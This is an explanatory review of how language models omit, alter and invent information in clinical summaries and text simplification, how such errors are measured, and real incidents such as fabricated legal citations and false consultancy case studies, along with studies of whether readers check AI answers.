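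Discharge summaries show a similar pattern. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians in San Francisco compared narratives of 100 hospital stays written by physicians and by a language model. Each had two reviewers, who weren't told who or what had written the narratives. They rated the physicians' and the model's narratives about equally for overall quality and had no clear preference. Healthcare Innovation reports that the model's narratives had more omissions and inaccuracies, but that the physicians' had just as many hallucinations.

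Some of the physicians' hallucinations may have been true. A doctor who treated the patient may know things that nobody wrote down, and a reviewer who has only the notes would count them as unsupported. The same problem affected the journalists' opening sentences in the BBC test. The model had only the notes, so unrecorded knowledge of the patient can't explain its hallucinations.

Average completeness scores can hide the worst cases. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), the model's notes averaged 4.00 out of 5 for completeness, close to the physicians' 4.16, but 8% of the ratings of the model's notes were only 2 out of 5, compared with 2% for the physicians' notes. One very incomplete note is more likely to harm the patient, and the professional standing of the doctor taking over, than many notes that are slightly less complete.

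A doctor usually edits the model's draft. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied this process on 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*. Residents changed a smaller share of the AI drafts than of those written by physicians, but senior doctors then found more errors in the AI versions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Few edits are therefore poor evidence that a draft was good.

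In a newer, more encouraging pilot at Stanford, a system built on a reasoning model emailed draft summaries overnight to the 11 senior doctors of one hospital unit for ten weeks. According to epocrates, Grolleau and colleagues concluded that such systems may be usable with minimal safety risk. But the safety results rely on the doctors' reports, and doctors can report an omission only if they notice it. Topaz, an outside expert quoted by The Hospitalist, thinks omissions are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently.

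### Why omission rates range from 3% to 61%

Asgari and colleagues found omissions in 3.45% of sentences. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, and hallucinations in 42%. The second omission rate is more than ten times the first mostly because it is a share of summaries rather than sentences.

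The formula for errors per document, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, makes the two studies roughly comparable. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, the average transcript had 110 sentences and the average note had 29.

| Errors found by Asgari and colleagues | Share of sentences | Notes with at least one, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 1.47% of note sentences | 35% |
| All omissions | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 98% |
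| Major omissions | 0.58% of transcript sentences | 47% |

Errors cluster, and some prompts were much worse than others, so the real shares of affected documents were probably lower. Even so, the hallucination rates of 1.47% and 42% are fairly close when both are counted by document. For omissions, the study with the much lower reported rate may have had more affected documents. The match at 47% for major omissions is a coincidence, but it suggests that the emergency reviewers ignored many gaps that Asgari's doctors would have recorded as minor. These reviewers also judged most errors fairly harmless, with an average score of 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm.

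Greetings, repetition and small talk also lower the omission rate, because they count towards the total number of transcript sentences even though no note should include them. If only a quarter of the transcript sentences had been worth recording, the same 1,712 omissions would be about 14% of the relevant sentences.

At the other extreme, Bedi and colleagues report that discharge summaries left out 61% of the sentences that GPT-5 had marked as important, using a human-written summary as a guide. That is about 219 missing sentences per patient. The summaries averaged 36 sentences, so even a good one wouldn't have included them all. Hospital notes often repeat information from day to day, so one missing diagnosis could count as a dozen missing sentences. Counting distinct facts would probably give a much lower rate.

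Two summaries of the Ontario test results differ widely. Seventeen of 20 products, or 85%, missed mental-health details at least once. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that 30% had incomplete documentation or omissions, which matches the six products that missed those details in both tests.

Even when studies use the same unit and denominator, someone has to decide what was important. Two clinicians who marked omissions for Bedi and colleagues agreed fairly well on hospital stays (F1 of 0.85) but less well on conversations (0.72). Given that much disagreement, a difference of a few points between two tools may reflect only who did the marking.

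Patients may also want a summary to record their values and feelings. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* compared AI summaries of consultations with human-written ones that covered these as well as symptoms. The AI summaries were clearly weaker, and adding examples to the prompt helped only modestly. If a patient tells her doctor that she would rather live with some pain than be too drowsy to look after her grandson, a note that records only the pain and the prescription could pass a purely clinical check, and the next doctor might then raise the dose.

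## Errors and losses in text simplification

A patient may ask a chatbot to put her hospital record into plain words. A simplified version can be as long as the original, so omissions are harder to justify than in a summary. But the model has to reword almost every sentence, and each change can alter the meaning.

### How each edit can go wrong

Simplifying a text mostly involves replacing difficult words, splitting long sentences, deleting details and adding explanations. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (Wu, Arase and Nagata, 2025) gives an example that combines the first three. The source sentence says that Johan, the first bassist of the Swedish band HammerFall, quit before the band released a studio album. A small model trained for the paper split the sentence in two, changed "quit" to "left" and dropped "studio". The result is easier to read and means almost the same, but it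 also rules out a live album before Johan left, which the source does not.

Replacing a word with a more general one is safe in some sentences but not in others. If "patients over 65 took drug X" is true, "adults took drug X" is also true. But the same swap makes "drug X lowers blood pressure in patients over 65" too broad, so a model's choice of a simpler word has to depend on the whole sentence.

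Splitting a sentence can break the connection between its parts. "Stop taking the tablets if you feel dizzy" might become "You may feel dizzy. Stop taking the tablets." The new version contains nearly all the same words, but it now instructs every patient to stop taking the tablets.

Deleting even a few words can change what a sentence permits. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified licence that omitted the phrase "in the Modified Version". The original let people add cover texts to modified copies of a document. Without the phrase, the simplified version also seemed to let people add them to the unmodified document, which the original implicitly forbids.

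The explanations a model adds when simplifying a text usually come from its memory, because the source's author assumed that readers wouldn't need them. They can therefore be wrong even if the model follows the source closely everywhere else.

### Insertions, deletions and substitutions

Devaraj and colleagues classify errors by what happens to the information in a sentence:

- **Insertion:** the simplified sentence contains something new. "I went on a trip last week" becomes "I went on a trip to Alaska last week."
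- **Deletion:** information disappears. "Yesterday I bought a bagel" becomes "I bought it."
- **Substitution:** information changes. A shelter with 100 cats and 200 dogs becomes one with 200 of each.

Each sentence gets a separate grade for each type. A grade of 0 means no change or a trivial one, 1 means a real change that preserves the main idea, and 2 means the main idea is lost. Gibberish gets −1. The faulty simplification of the drug X trial, "This medicine will bring your blood pressure down. A few older people felt a little dizzy", has errors of all three types. It inserts "a little", deletes the fact that the patients stopped taking the drug, and substitutes a promised result for an average one.

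Devaraj and colleagues had three annotators grade each sentence in samples from two collections. One pairs Wikipedia sentences with their counterparts in Simple English Wikipedia, and the other contains news stories that professional editors had rewritten for the easiest of several reading levels. The annotators also graded the output of five models that predate today's chatbots, including T5 and ACCESS. The table gives the percentage of sentences with grade 1, then the percentage with grade 2.

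| Simplified by | Insertion | Deletion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Wikipedia | 6.3 / 0.3 | 18.0 / 3.5 | 6.7 / 0.9 |
| ACCESS, Wikipedia | 8.2 / 0.9 | 34.9 / 5.7 | 18.6 / 8.2 |
| People, news | 20.2 / 11.1 | 40.8 / 42.9 | 3.8 / 0.8 |
| T5, news | 9.6 / 7.0 | 43.7 / 26.9 | 5.9 / 0.0 |

By these grades, professional editors lost the main idea of 43% of the news sentences. That overstates the damage, because the editors rewrote whole articles and could move information into a neighbouring sentence that the annotators didn't see. But the models were trained on the same isolated pairs, so they probably learned to delete information. The models must have introduced many of the substitution errors themselves, because in seven of eight comparisons they made more of them than the people whose texts they had learned from.

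SARI, the most popular automatic score for simplification, barely detects these errors. It rewards a system for adding, keeping and deleting the same words as a human editor. Its correlation with the grades ranged from −0.28 to 0.27, depending on the model, the collection and the type of error, so a higher score didn't reliably mean fewer errors. Measures of similarity between the output and the source detected deletions fairly well but hardly any substitutions, probably because a substitution can be as small as one word, such as changing 100 cats to 200.

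In HALoGEN, Ravichander and colleagues applied the same classification to large language models that are now several generations old. When the models simplified Wikipedia passages, 5% of the claims in GPT-4's output and 6% of those in GPT-3.5's had no support in the source. For 12 of the 14 models, the rate of unsupported claims was higher in simplifications than in summaries of news articles. Llama-3 70B, for example, had a rate of 8% for simplifications and 2% for summaries. The texts differ, but one likely reason is that a simplification has to change the source's wording, while a summary can reuse it.

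Ravichander and colleagues also examined 100 unsupported claims from the better models and found insertions in 49, substitutions in 49 and deletions in 7. Some claims contained more than one type. Over 90% of the insertions and substitutions were severe. The sample could include a deletion only if it made the remaining text unsupported, so the low count doesn't show that the models rarely left things out.

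### When an explanation counts as an error

HALoGEN counts even true additions as hallucinations, so a model that adds "Blood pressure is the force of the blood against the artery walls" to a report on drug X scores worse than one that leaves "blood pressure" unexplained. Some of the insertions that Ravichander and colleagues graded as severe may have been helpful explanations, since a definition can easily count as a new idea.

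Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, deal with this by asking whether the reader needs the additional fact. They compare three sets: the facts in the source, the facts in the output, and the facts that are important for the purpose of the simplification. The important facts may include some that the source lacks, such as definitions. For a patient reading about drug X, the categories might work like this:

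| Change | In the source | In the output | Important | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds what blood pressure is | No | Yes | Yes | Clarification, not an error |
| Adds the year the drug went on sale | No | Yes | No | Out-of-scope generation, an error |
| Drops the number of participants | Yes | No | No | Summarisation, not an error |
| Drops the dizziness | Yes | No | Yes | Loss of informative content, an error |

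Only true statements count as important facts, so a false explanation can't pass as a clarification. To apply the scheme, a checker has to check explanations against what is known about the world and everything else against the source. The checker also needs to know who the reader is, because a language learner may not need a technical detail that a layperson needs to understand the findings.

Ten annotators used the scheme to label 2,659 simplified sentences from scientific abstracts. All the sentences came from language-model systems that research teams had entered in a 2024 competition. The annotators found at least one error in 69% of the sentences, although this includes bad punctuation and stray formatting. They found that 19.6% of the sentences lost important content, 15.7% added out-of-scope material, 13.5% contradicted the source, 11.5% overgeneralised and only 0.9% contradicted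 general knowledge.

These rates depend heavily on who did the labelling. When five annotators labelled the same 104 sentences, their agreement on errors of information and simplification was between 0.02 and 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One annotator was only 56% consistent on sentences that appeared twice. Even people therefore find it difficult to apply the distinction between a clarification and an unnecessary addition, although it is clear in theory.

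### Words that become too vague

A simplification can mention every topic in the original and still be too vague to tell the reader much. Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *INFOLOSSQA*, studied this in 104 abstracts of medical trials that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had simplified. The model's age makes the results mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful. Annotators trained in linguistics imagined a patient who could benefit from understanding the trial. They looked for lost information that this patient might want, and wrote a question and answer about each loss. Two annotators worked separately on each abstract and wrote about five question-answer pairs each, for a total of 1,000 across all the abstracts.

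When GPT-4 lost information, it left it out completely in 25.9% of cases and oversimplified it in the other 74.1%. Its simplified versions were only about 13% shorter than the originals, so a lack of space doesn't explain most of the loss. The methods sections accounted for 41.7% of the losses and the conclusions for 3.5%. A patient could come away with roughly the right conclusion but little idea of how the researchers reached it, which makes it hard to judge how far to trust the result.

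Some conclusions changed, though. One trial tested arm-cranking, which is like pedalling with the hands, combined with electrical muscle stimulation of the legs. The original conclusion was that this improved "brachial artery endothelial function" more than arm-cranking alone. GPT-4 wrote that it "can improve arm function". The brachial artery is the main artery of the upper arm, and the endothelium is its inner lining, which helps it widen when more blood flows through. The researchers had measured how much the artery widened, not how well people could use their arms. Someone with a weak arm after a stroke could easily think from the simplified sentence that the exercise would help them lift things.

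For this passage, the annotators asked how the researchers measured the effect of EMS, and the answer is that they looked at the widening of the artery. Another question concerns the original's mention of both single and repeated use, which the simplified sentence omits. The annotators had to write questions that would make sense to someone who had read only the simplified text. "On what timeframes does EMS improve training?" meets this condition, but a question about "acute and chronic applications" doesn't, because the simplified text doesn't mention them.

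Trienes and colleagues count "arm function" as lost information. Devaraj and colleagues would probably call it a substitution, and an entailment test would reject it as unsupported. A study of omissions and a study of hallucinations could therefore both count this error, or both miss it.

The annotators agreed only moderately on which original sentences had lost something, with an agreement score of 0.50 out of 1, and much less on the exact words.

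### The SimpleText competitions of 2025 and 2026

Some additions have nothing to do with the source. One system simplified an abstract about enlarging digital images and added that the methods were meant to help people with mental health problems. Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* that this can happen when a system gives the model one sentence at a time, as many do. After simplifying the sentence, the model may add another that would plausibly come next, although it hasn't seen the rest of the abstract. In the 2024 round of SimpleText, an annual competition in simplifying scientific texts, 17 of 36 entries added whole unsupported sentences to at least a tenth of their inputs.

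The 2025 competition asked teams to detect such additions. In the first test, they had to label about 3,400 sentences as "spurious" or not. About 90% of the sentences were spurious, so a program that flags every sentence gets an F1 of 0.95. The best system without access to the source also scored 0.95, and the best with access scored 0.99. One of the top entries flagged practically everything. AUROC isn't inflated by the high share of spurious sentences, and a score of 0.5 is chance. By that measure, the systems without the source scored at most 0.70, while the best with it reached 0.98.

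The organisers labelled a sentence as spurious if more than 10% of its words and punctuation marks didn't align with the source. In a 20-word sentence, three simpler words could be enough, even if they preserve the meaning. The test therefore mostly measures whether a system can detect new wording, so even the 0.98 doesn't show that the system recognises false statements, and the 90% is not a hallucination rate.

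The second test used the 2,659 sentences that annotators had labelled by hand, with their 14 types of error. The teams' best F1 for recognising error-free sentences was 0.76, compared with about 0.47 for calling every sentence error-free. They did much worse at naming the kind of error, even when the organisers combined the 14 types into four groups:

| Group of errors | Example | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
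| Alignment | Adding an unrelated answer | 0.47 |
| Simplification | Losing important content | 0.37 |
| Fluency | Repeating a sentence | 0.32 |
| Information | Contradicting the source | 0.30 |

The training data probably contributed to these low scores, because the organisers had created its errors artificially, while the test contained natural ones. Detectors trained on HaluEval had a similar problem.

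A third test asked teams to avoid additions in the first place. One team used Llama 3.1 8B. Its original version added unsupported sentences to 394 of 9,160 inputs (4.3%), while a version designed to stay close to the source did so for only 17 (0.2%). But the second version was also shorter, at 63% of the source's length instead of 83%, and removed much more of the original wording. Some of the improvement in faithfulness may therefore have come from leaving content out.

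Marturi and Elwazzan (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*, had a model compare each finished simplification with the source and correct it where necessary. The number of simplifications with additional text fell only slightly for whole abstracts, from 538 to 504 out of 666, and rose for single sentences, from 206 to 477 out of 9,160. These counts are rough because they are based on leftover sentences at the end of the output. They can include the model's comments on its own work, and they miss a wrong number in the middle of a sentence. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a second pass by a language model makes a simplification more faithful.

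The organisers planned to repeat the detection task in 2026, according to *CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track Simplify Scientific Text (and Nothing More)*. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*, lists five new error classes: leaked instructions, ungrounded injection, generation failure, repetitive content and grounded overgeneration. The winning team, AIIR Lab, reached an F1 of 0.82 at detecting errors and classified 82.7% of cases correctly. Condrey came second with 0.81 and 80.4%. Because the classes changed from 2025, the scores don't show how much detectors improved in a year. Most sentences had no error, which makes high accuracy easier to achieve.

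Condrey trained a detector on 350,000 labelled examples. Its F1 was 0.92 on the development data but 0.81 on the final test, so a company that tries such a detector only on familiar material will probably overestimate how well it works. Condrey also found that errors tended to come in runs, so once a model had started to add unsupported material, the next sentences were likely to be faulty too.

The competition also shows that simplifications by newer models can differ greatly in length. Condrey had Claude Sonnet 4 simplify single sentences from medical reviews, telling it to keep roughly the same length and add no explanations. The results were 73% as long as the originals and got the highest SARI score of any sentence-level entry. For whole abstracts, Condrey used Llama 3.3 70B, whose versions were only 28% as long and, in Condrey's judgement, too short to preserve the facts. The prompts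 also differed, so the model may not be the only cause. Leaving out explanations prevents one kind of error in Claude's version, but readers must look up any difficult term that has no simple equivalent.

### Whether readers understand more

In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) asked readers from other scientific and technical fields to compare summaries of computer science papers with versions simplified by GPT-4o mini. In 73 of 92 comparisons, readers found the simplified version easier to understand, and in 70 they found its sentences simpler. When judging which version sounded more natural, however, they saw no difference in 42 comparisons and preferred the original in 14.

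This is good evidence that the readers liked the simplified versions, but it doesn't show that they understood the papers correctly. A reader may find "arm function" clear and still be wrong about what the trial measured. Some of GPT-4o mini's changes could mislead in a similar way. It changed one paper's F1 of 86.6% to an "accuracy" of 86.6%, which is a different measure. In another paper, it changed an "arbitrary threshold" to a "chosen limit", which omits that there was no particular reason for the choice.

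Computer scientists then edited 47 of the texts. They often restored technical terms, for instance by changing "computer-based dictionary" back to "computational lexicon". Their versions scored at grade 13 on a standard readability formula, about one school year above GPT-4o mini's. The added difficulty is reasonable if the reader needs the exact term to find other work on the subject, but probably not if they only want to know what the paper is about.

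Research on language learners, reviewed by Wu, Arase and Nagata, supports simplification more directly. Added explanations and background information can improve reading comprehension, which is another reason not to treat every explanation as an error. Beginners and intermediate learners benefit from simpler words and sentences combined with some deletions, while advanced learners gain less from deletions. However, these findings concern people learning a language, and a patient who speaks the language fluently may struggle more with medical concepts than with sentence structure.

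In *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI*, Nandiraju, Leroy and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which language models simplified hospital discharge summaries and clinic letters. The simplified versions were easier to read but left out important details, and the simplified discharge summaries also contained hallucinations. Nandiraju and colleagues add that readability formulas, though popular, haven't been shown to increase understanding. A hospital that checks only the reading level of its simplified letters could therefore miss omissions that matter to patients.

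### Putting lost facts back

Nandiraju and colleagues tested whether a feedback loop could restore what a simplification had lost. They had GPT-4 simplify 50 rheumatology texts from the *British Medical Journal*. A program then listed medical terms from the original that were missing from the simplified version, and GPT-4 rewrote the text to include them. The researchers compared this with restoring frequent words from the original, only the three terms that GPT-4 considered most important, or terms picked at random.

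They measured success by similarity to the original, using cosine similarity (which compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning) and ROUGE-1 (which measures word overlap). Both have a maximum of 1.

| What GPT-4 had to put back | Cosine similarity | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| All missing medical terms | 0.916 | 0.656 |
| All missing frequent words | 0.899 | 0.624 |
| A larger random set of medical terms | 0.897 | 0.605 |
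| The three terms GPT-4 ranked highest | 0.876 | 0.536 |
| Three random terms | 0.863 | 0.545 |

Restoring all the medical terms scored best on these measures, but they reward similarity to the original text, so the unsimplified original would score a perfect 1. When Nandiraju and colleagues compared automatic summaries of the texts instead, restoring all the terms had the lowest cosine similarity of the five methods. They didn't test the new versions on readers, so it is unclear whether the restored terms helped or just made the text difficult again.

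The three terms GPT-4 chose were hardly better than three random ones, and slightly worse by ROUGE-1. The loop can find missing terms but can't identify which ones the patient needs. Searching for terms also wouldn't catch a dropped "if" or "only", which can matter more than the name of a protein.

Trienes and colleagues suggest leaving the simplified text unchanged and offering their questions and answers alongside it. A patient who wonders what "arm function" means could then open the answer about the artery, and other readers could ignore it. This avoids making the main text harder to read, but a model still has to find the missing information. Experts who judged more than 400 question-answer pairs written by models found that the models were good at writing questions and answers but didn't reliably identify what the simplification had lost.

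## What happens when the errors reach readers

An error does harm when someone acts on it without noticing. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue prosecuting a boy for something he allegedly did at age 11. Her written reasons cited a nonexistent Court of Appeal decision, *R v J*, three times. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search.

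The prosecutor could have looked up the cited case in a legal database. Six days later the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision, and the false citation stayed in. The boy's lawyers received the written reasons in October, more than five months after the decision, and found the error. The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome. Rose (2026) notes in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the Crown Prosecution Service had already put a fictitious case before that court.

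### What checking costs

Looking up one court decision takes a few minutes, but checking a whole text takes much longer. The two postgraduates who checked claims for HalluHard needed about five minutes per claim. At that speed, an answer with 20 claims takes an hour and 40 minutes to check, which is usually far more time than the model saved.

Checking also finds fewer errors per hour as models improve. If each claim takes five minutes to check and one in ten is wrong, a reader who checks everything finds an error about every 50 minutes. If one in a hundred is wrong, finding one takes more than eight hours. Most people would give up long before that, which is reasonable for a dinner recipe. But a single false citation in a court filing can be expensive, and there are usually few enough citations to check them all.

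The wording of an answer gives readers little help in choosing which claims to check. A model produces an invented case name the same way as a real one, by choosing likely words, so both look equally plausible. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a study in which several participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

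### Invented cases and quotations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about material that AI had invented. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A decision is normally included only if the court found or implied that someone relied on such material. The database also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

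Most of the American cases involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in mid-October, 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. Where the database gave a sum of money for a lawyer's case, the median was $3,000, but these sums include legal fees as well as fines.

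In one of the first well-known cases, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

Newer errors are often harder to find. In February 2026, a US appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for a brief she had drafted largely or entirely with AI. The ruling, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), lists 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. She had attributed nearly all the quotations to real decisions, so finding the errors required searching each decision for the quoted words, not just looking up the case name. She also cited one decision as overturning a penalty that it had upheld.

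The lawyer blamed the false quotations on summaries from public legal websites. The judges searched the summaries of the cases she had cited and found none of the quotations. They said they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

By then the same court had already set aside the penalty her side was appealing against, so her side did not lose the appeal because of the false quotations. They mostly took up the judges' time. In another case, a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations nearly $39,000 for their work, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

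In *Fletcher*, the judges wrote that the problem was getting worse. Charlotin's figures have since fallen, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. But some of it may be temporary, because decisions can take a while to reach the database. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but has only 117 for the fourth quarter so far, so at least 33 of the new cases must belong to earlier quarters. More cases from those quarters may still be added.

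### Consultancy reports

KPMG published a report in October 2025 on how companies use agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks by itself. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, later checked the report's 45 references. Five accurately identified a real source, 28 had reworded titles or invented details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace, according to Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI by Using AI*.

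Some of the case studies were also false. KPMG had written that Emirates' chatbot Sara could change passengers' bookings by itself. Sara was a mobile assistant from 2023 that could not do this, according to *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed KPMG's claims about them, and the Financial Times verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

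KPMG could have caught many of these errors by asking the companies before publication. Readers were less likely to catch them, because few people who read about a bank's software will contact the bank. By June 2026, when the story broke, the report had been public for about eight months, and InternetUA reports that its false claims had already reached ChatGPT and Gemini. GPTZero's chief executive calls such repeated errors "secondary hallucinations". Comparing a chatbot's answer with the KPMG report would not reveal them, because the report contains the same errors.

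Other firms besides KPMG were affected. GPTZero also found made-up sources in a report by EY Canada, and fake footnotes and citations in four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) describes the PwC case in a summary labelled as AI-generated. Academic reviewers miss invented references too. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reports that papers accepted by NeurIPS contained over 100 invented references.

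### News alerts and a chatbot's promise

In December 2024, the BBC complained to Apple after its iPhone software combined several BBC notifications into one summary, which falsely included "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione was accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. In January 2025, the BBC reported that another summary had named Luke Littler as the winner of the darts world championship before he had played the final.

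The BBC's own alerts were correct, but the summaries appeared under its name, so readers had no obvious reason to suspect Apple's software. No editor saw a summary before it reached the phone. Readers could have tapped the summary to open the article, but people often read alerts to avoid opening the article. Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly, then suspended them for news and entertainment apps later that month.

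A company may have to compensate a customer who relies on a wrong answer from its chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada later refused the refund.

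In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, to a customer who had relied on a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada argued that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal replied that a customer has no reason to know that one part of the airline's website is accurate and another is not. The decision does not bind other courts, and a chatbot from 2022 was probably not a large language model, but the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on the technology. Unlike a lawyer, who has a professional duty to check a citation before filing it, this customer was entitled to trust the company's answer.

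### Whether people notice and check

In a review of existing research, summarised by Analysis Group (2026), Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey argue that researchers often confuse scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism means recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking, verification means consulting other sources, and reliance means using the answer in a decision. A reader can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still believe it. The article reviews other people's studies, so it doesn't provide its own figure for how often readers accept wrong answers.

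Yazan and colleagues measured verification and reliance separately. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 showed each person three right answers and three wrong ones, with links. Some people saw a neutral version and others a warm one, which used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" Everyone could question the chatbot further, open a Google search with one click or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

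Checking was largely a matter of habit. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for every question, and 63 never did. Whether people checked did not clearly depend on whether the chatbot was right. People who generally trusted chatbots were less likely to check.

The chatbot's links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people visited. People may have found the Google button more convenient, so this doesn't mean that they always ignore links. It does suggest that citations are weak protection against errors unless readers have a reason to open them.

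The published regression implies that a participant with average trust, confidence and other characteristics chose the chatbot's wrong answer roughly a third of the time with the neutral version and half the time with the warm one. These are estimates for a typical person and question, not shares of all responses. The effect of warmth is also less certain than it looks from these figures, because it was statistically significant only when the chatbot was wrong, not across all the questions.

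Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not make people more accurate. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions with conflicting or misleading search results, which made this a hard test. One question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The expected answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia page ranked Venezuela higher. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better overall, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who uses them.

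Some features of the experiment probably made people look more careful than they are. They knew the extension was recording their visits, and the search button encouraged them to check. The researchers also excluded anyone who had copied all six answers and finished in under five minutes, which may have removed some of the most trusting participants. However, the chatbot was wrong half the time on questions picked to be difficult, so people had more errors to catch than they usually would.

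Research is mixed on whether searching helps people recognise false information. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) cites a study by Tu in which people who looked up related information judged news headlines more accurately. But Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. A search can lead to other pages that repeat the error, and a reader may take one of them as confirmation.

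Warnings attached to a particular answer can help. In an experiment on medical questions, Kim and colleagues (2024) had an AI system express uncertainty in phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". People then agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. General reminders may have less effect. The court that decided *Fletcher* had considered requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-written text, but instead posted a notice reminding them to check their filings. False citations kept appearing in filings. The notice may have prevented other errors, but court decisions would not show those.

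### What incident counts leave out

A list of known incidents depends on much more than how often models make mistakes:

> recorded incidents = uses × errors per use × share noticed × share recorded

Charlotin's count fell by 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026. If lawyers and litigants used AI 25% more over that period, and courts noticed and recorded the same share of errors, then errors per use fell by 35%. But if courts also noticed only half as large a share, perhaps because a false quotation is harder to spot than an invented case, then errors per use rose by 30%. It is impossible to tell from the count alone whether errors per use fell or rose, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI.

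Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Social Science Space called an earlier total of 719 tiny compared with all the cases brought to American courts each year. The comparison is fair for known cases, but it is a poor guide to the risk for someone who uses AI to write a brief, because most of those court cases may have involved no AI and some errors go undetected.

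The chance of discovery also differs greatly between fields. In court, an opposing lawyer has a good reason to look up every citation. Consultancy reports rarely get such scrutiny. GPTZero, which found the errors at KPMG, PwC Middle East and EY Canada, sells detection software, so it has a commercial interest in finding and publicising such errors. A field may have no known incidents because nobody has looked for them. Even within one field, totals depend on which cases are included. For example, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) combines suspected and confirmed cases.

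Omissions almost never appear in these records, because a brief that leaves out an important precedent has no false citation to look up. If a simplified leaflet leaves out the warning that a drug can cause dizziness, a patient who falls may blame her age or a loose rug. Her doctor might blame the drug, but would have to read the leaflet to learn that the warning was missing.

Incident counts also leave out the errors that people catch in time. A lawyer who deletes a false quotation before filing a brief has no reason to report it, and neither does a doctor who corrects a draft note. The counts can't show how well checking works, because they include only cases in which the first check failed or nobody checked.

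### Whether the tools still help overall

People can still benefit from a tool that sometimes misleads them. Yazan and colleagues cite several experiments that compared chatbots with ordinary search. In a study by Liang and colleagues that used 24 tasks, people performed no differently with Bing Chat than with Bing Search, but needed less time and fewer clicks. Kaiser and colleagues asked people to choose the best of several options using ChatGPT or Google, and the ChatGPT users visited fewer websites without doing worse. In a study by Si and colleagues, people checked claims faster with a chatbot's help than by reading Wikipedia passages, and were about as accurate.

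These experiments are better evidence that chatbots save effort than that they improve accuracy. Average results can also hide cases where people did worse, as they did in the study by Si and colleagues when the chatbot's explanation was wrong. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people with access to the AI were less accurate overall than those without it, even though they could search the web.

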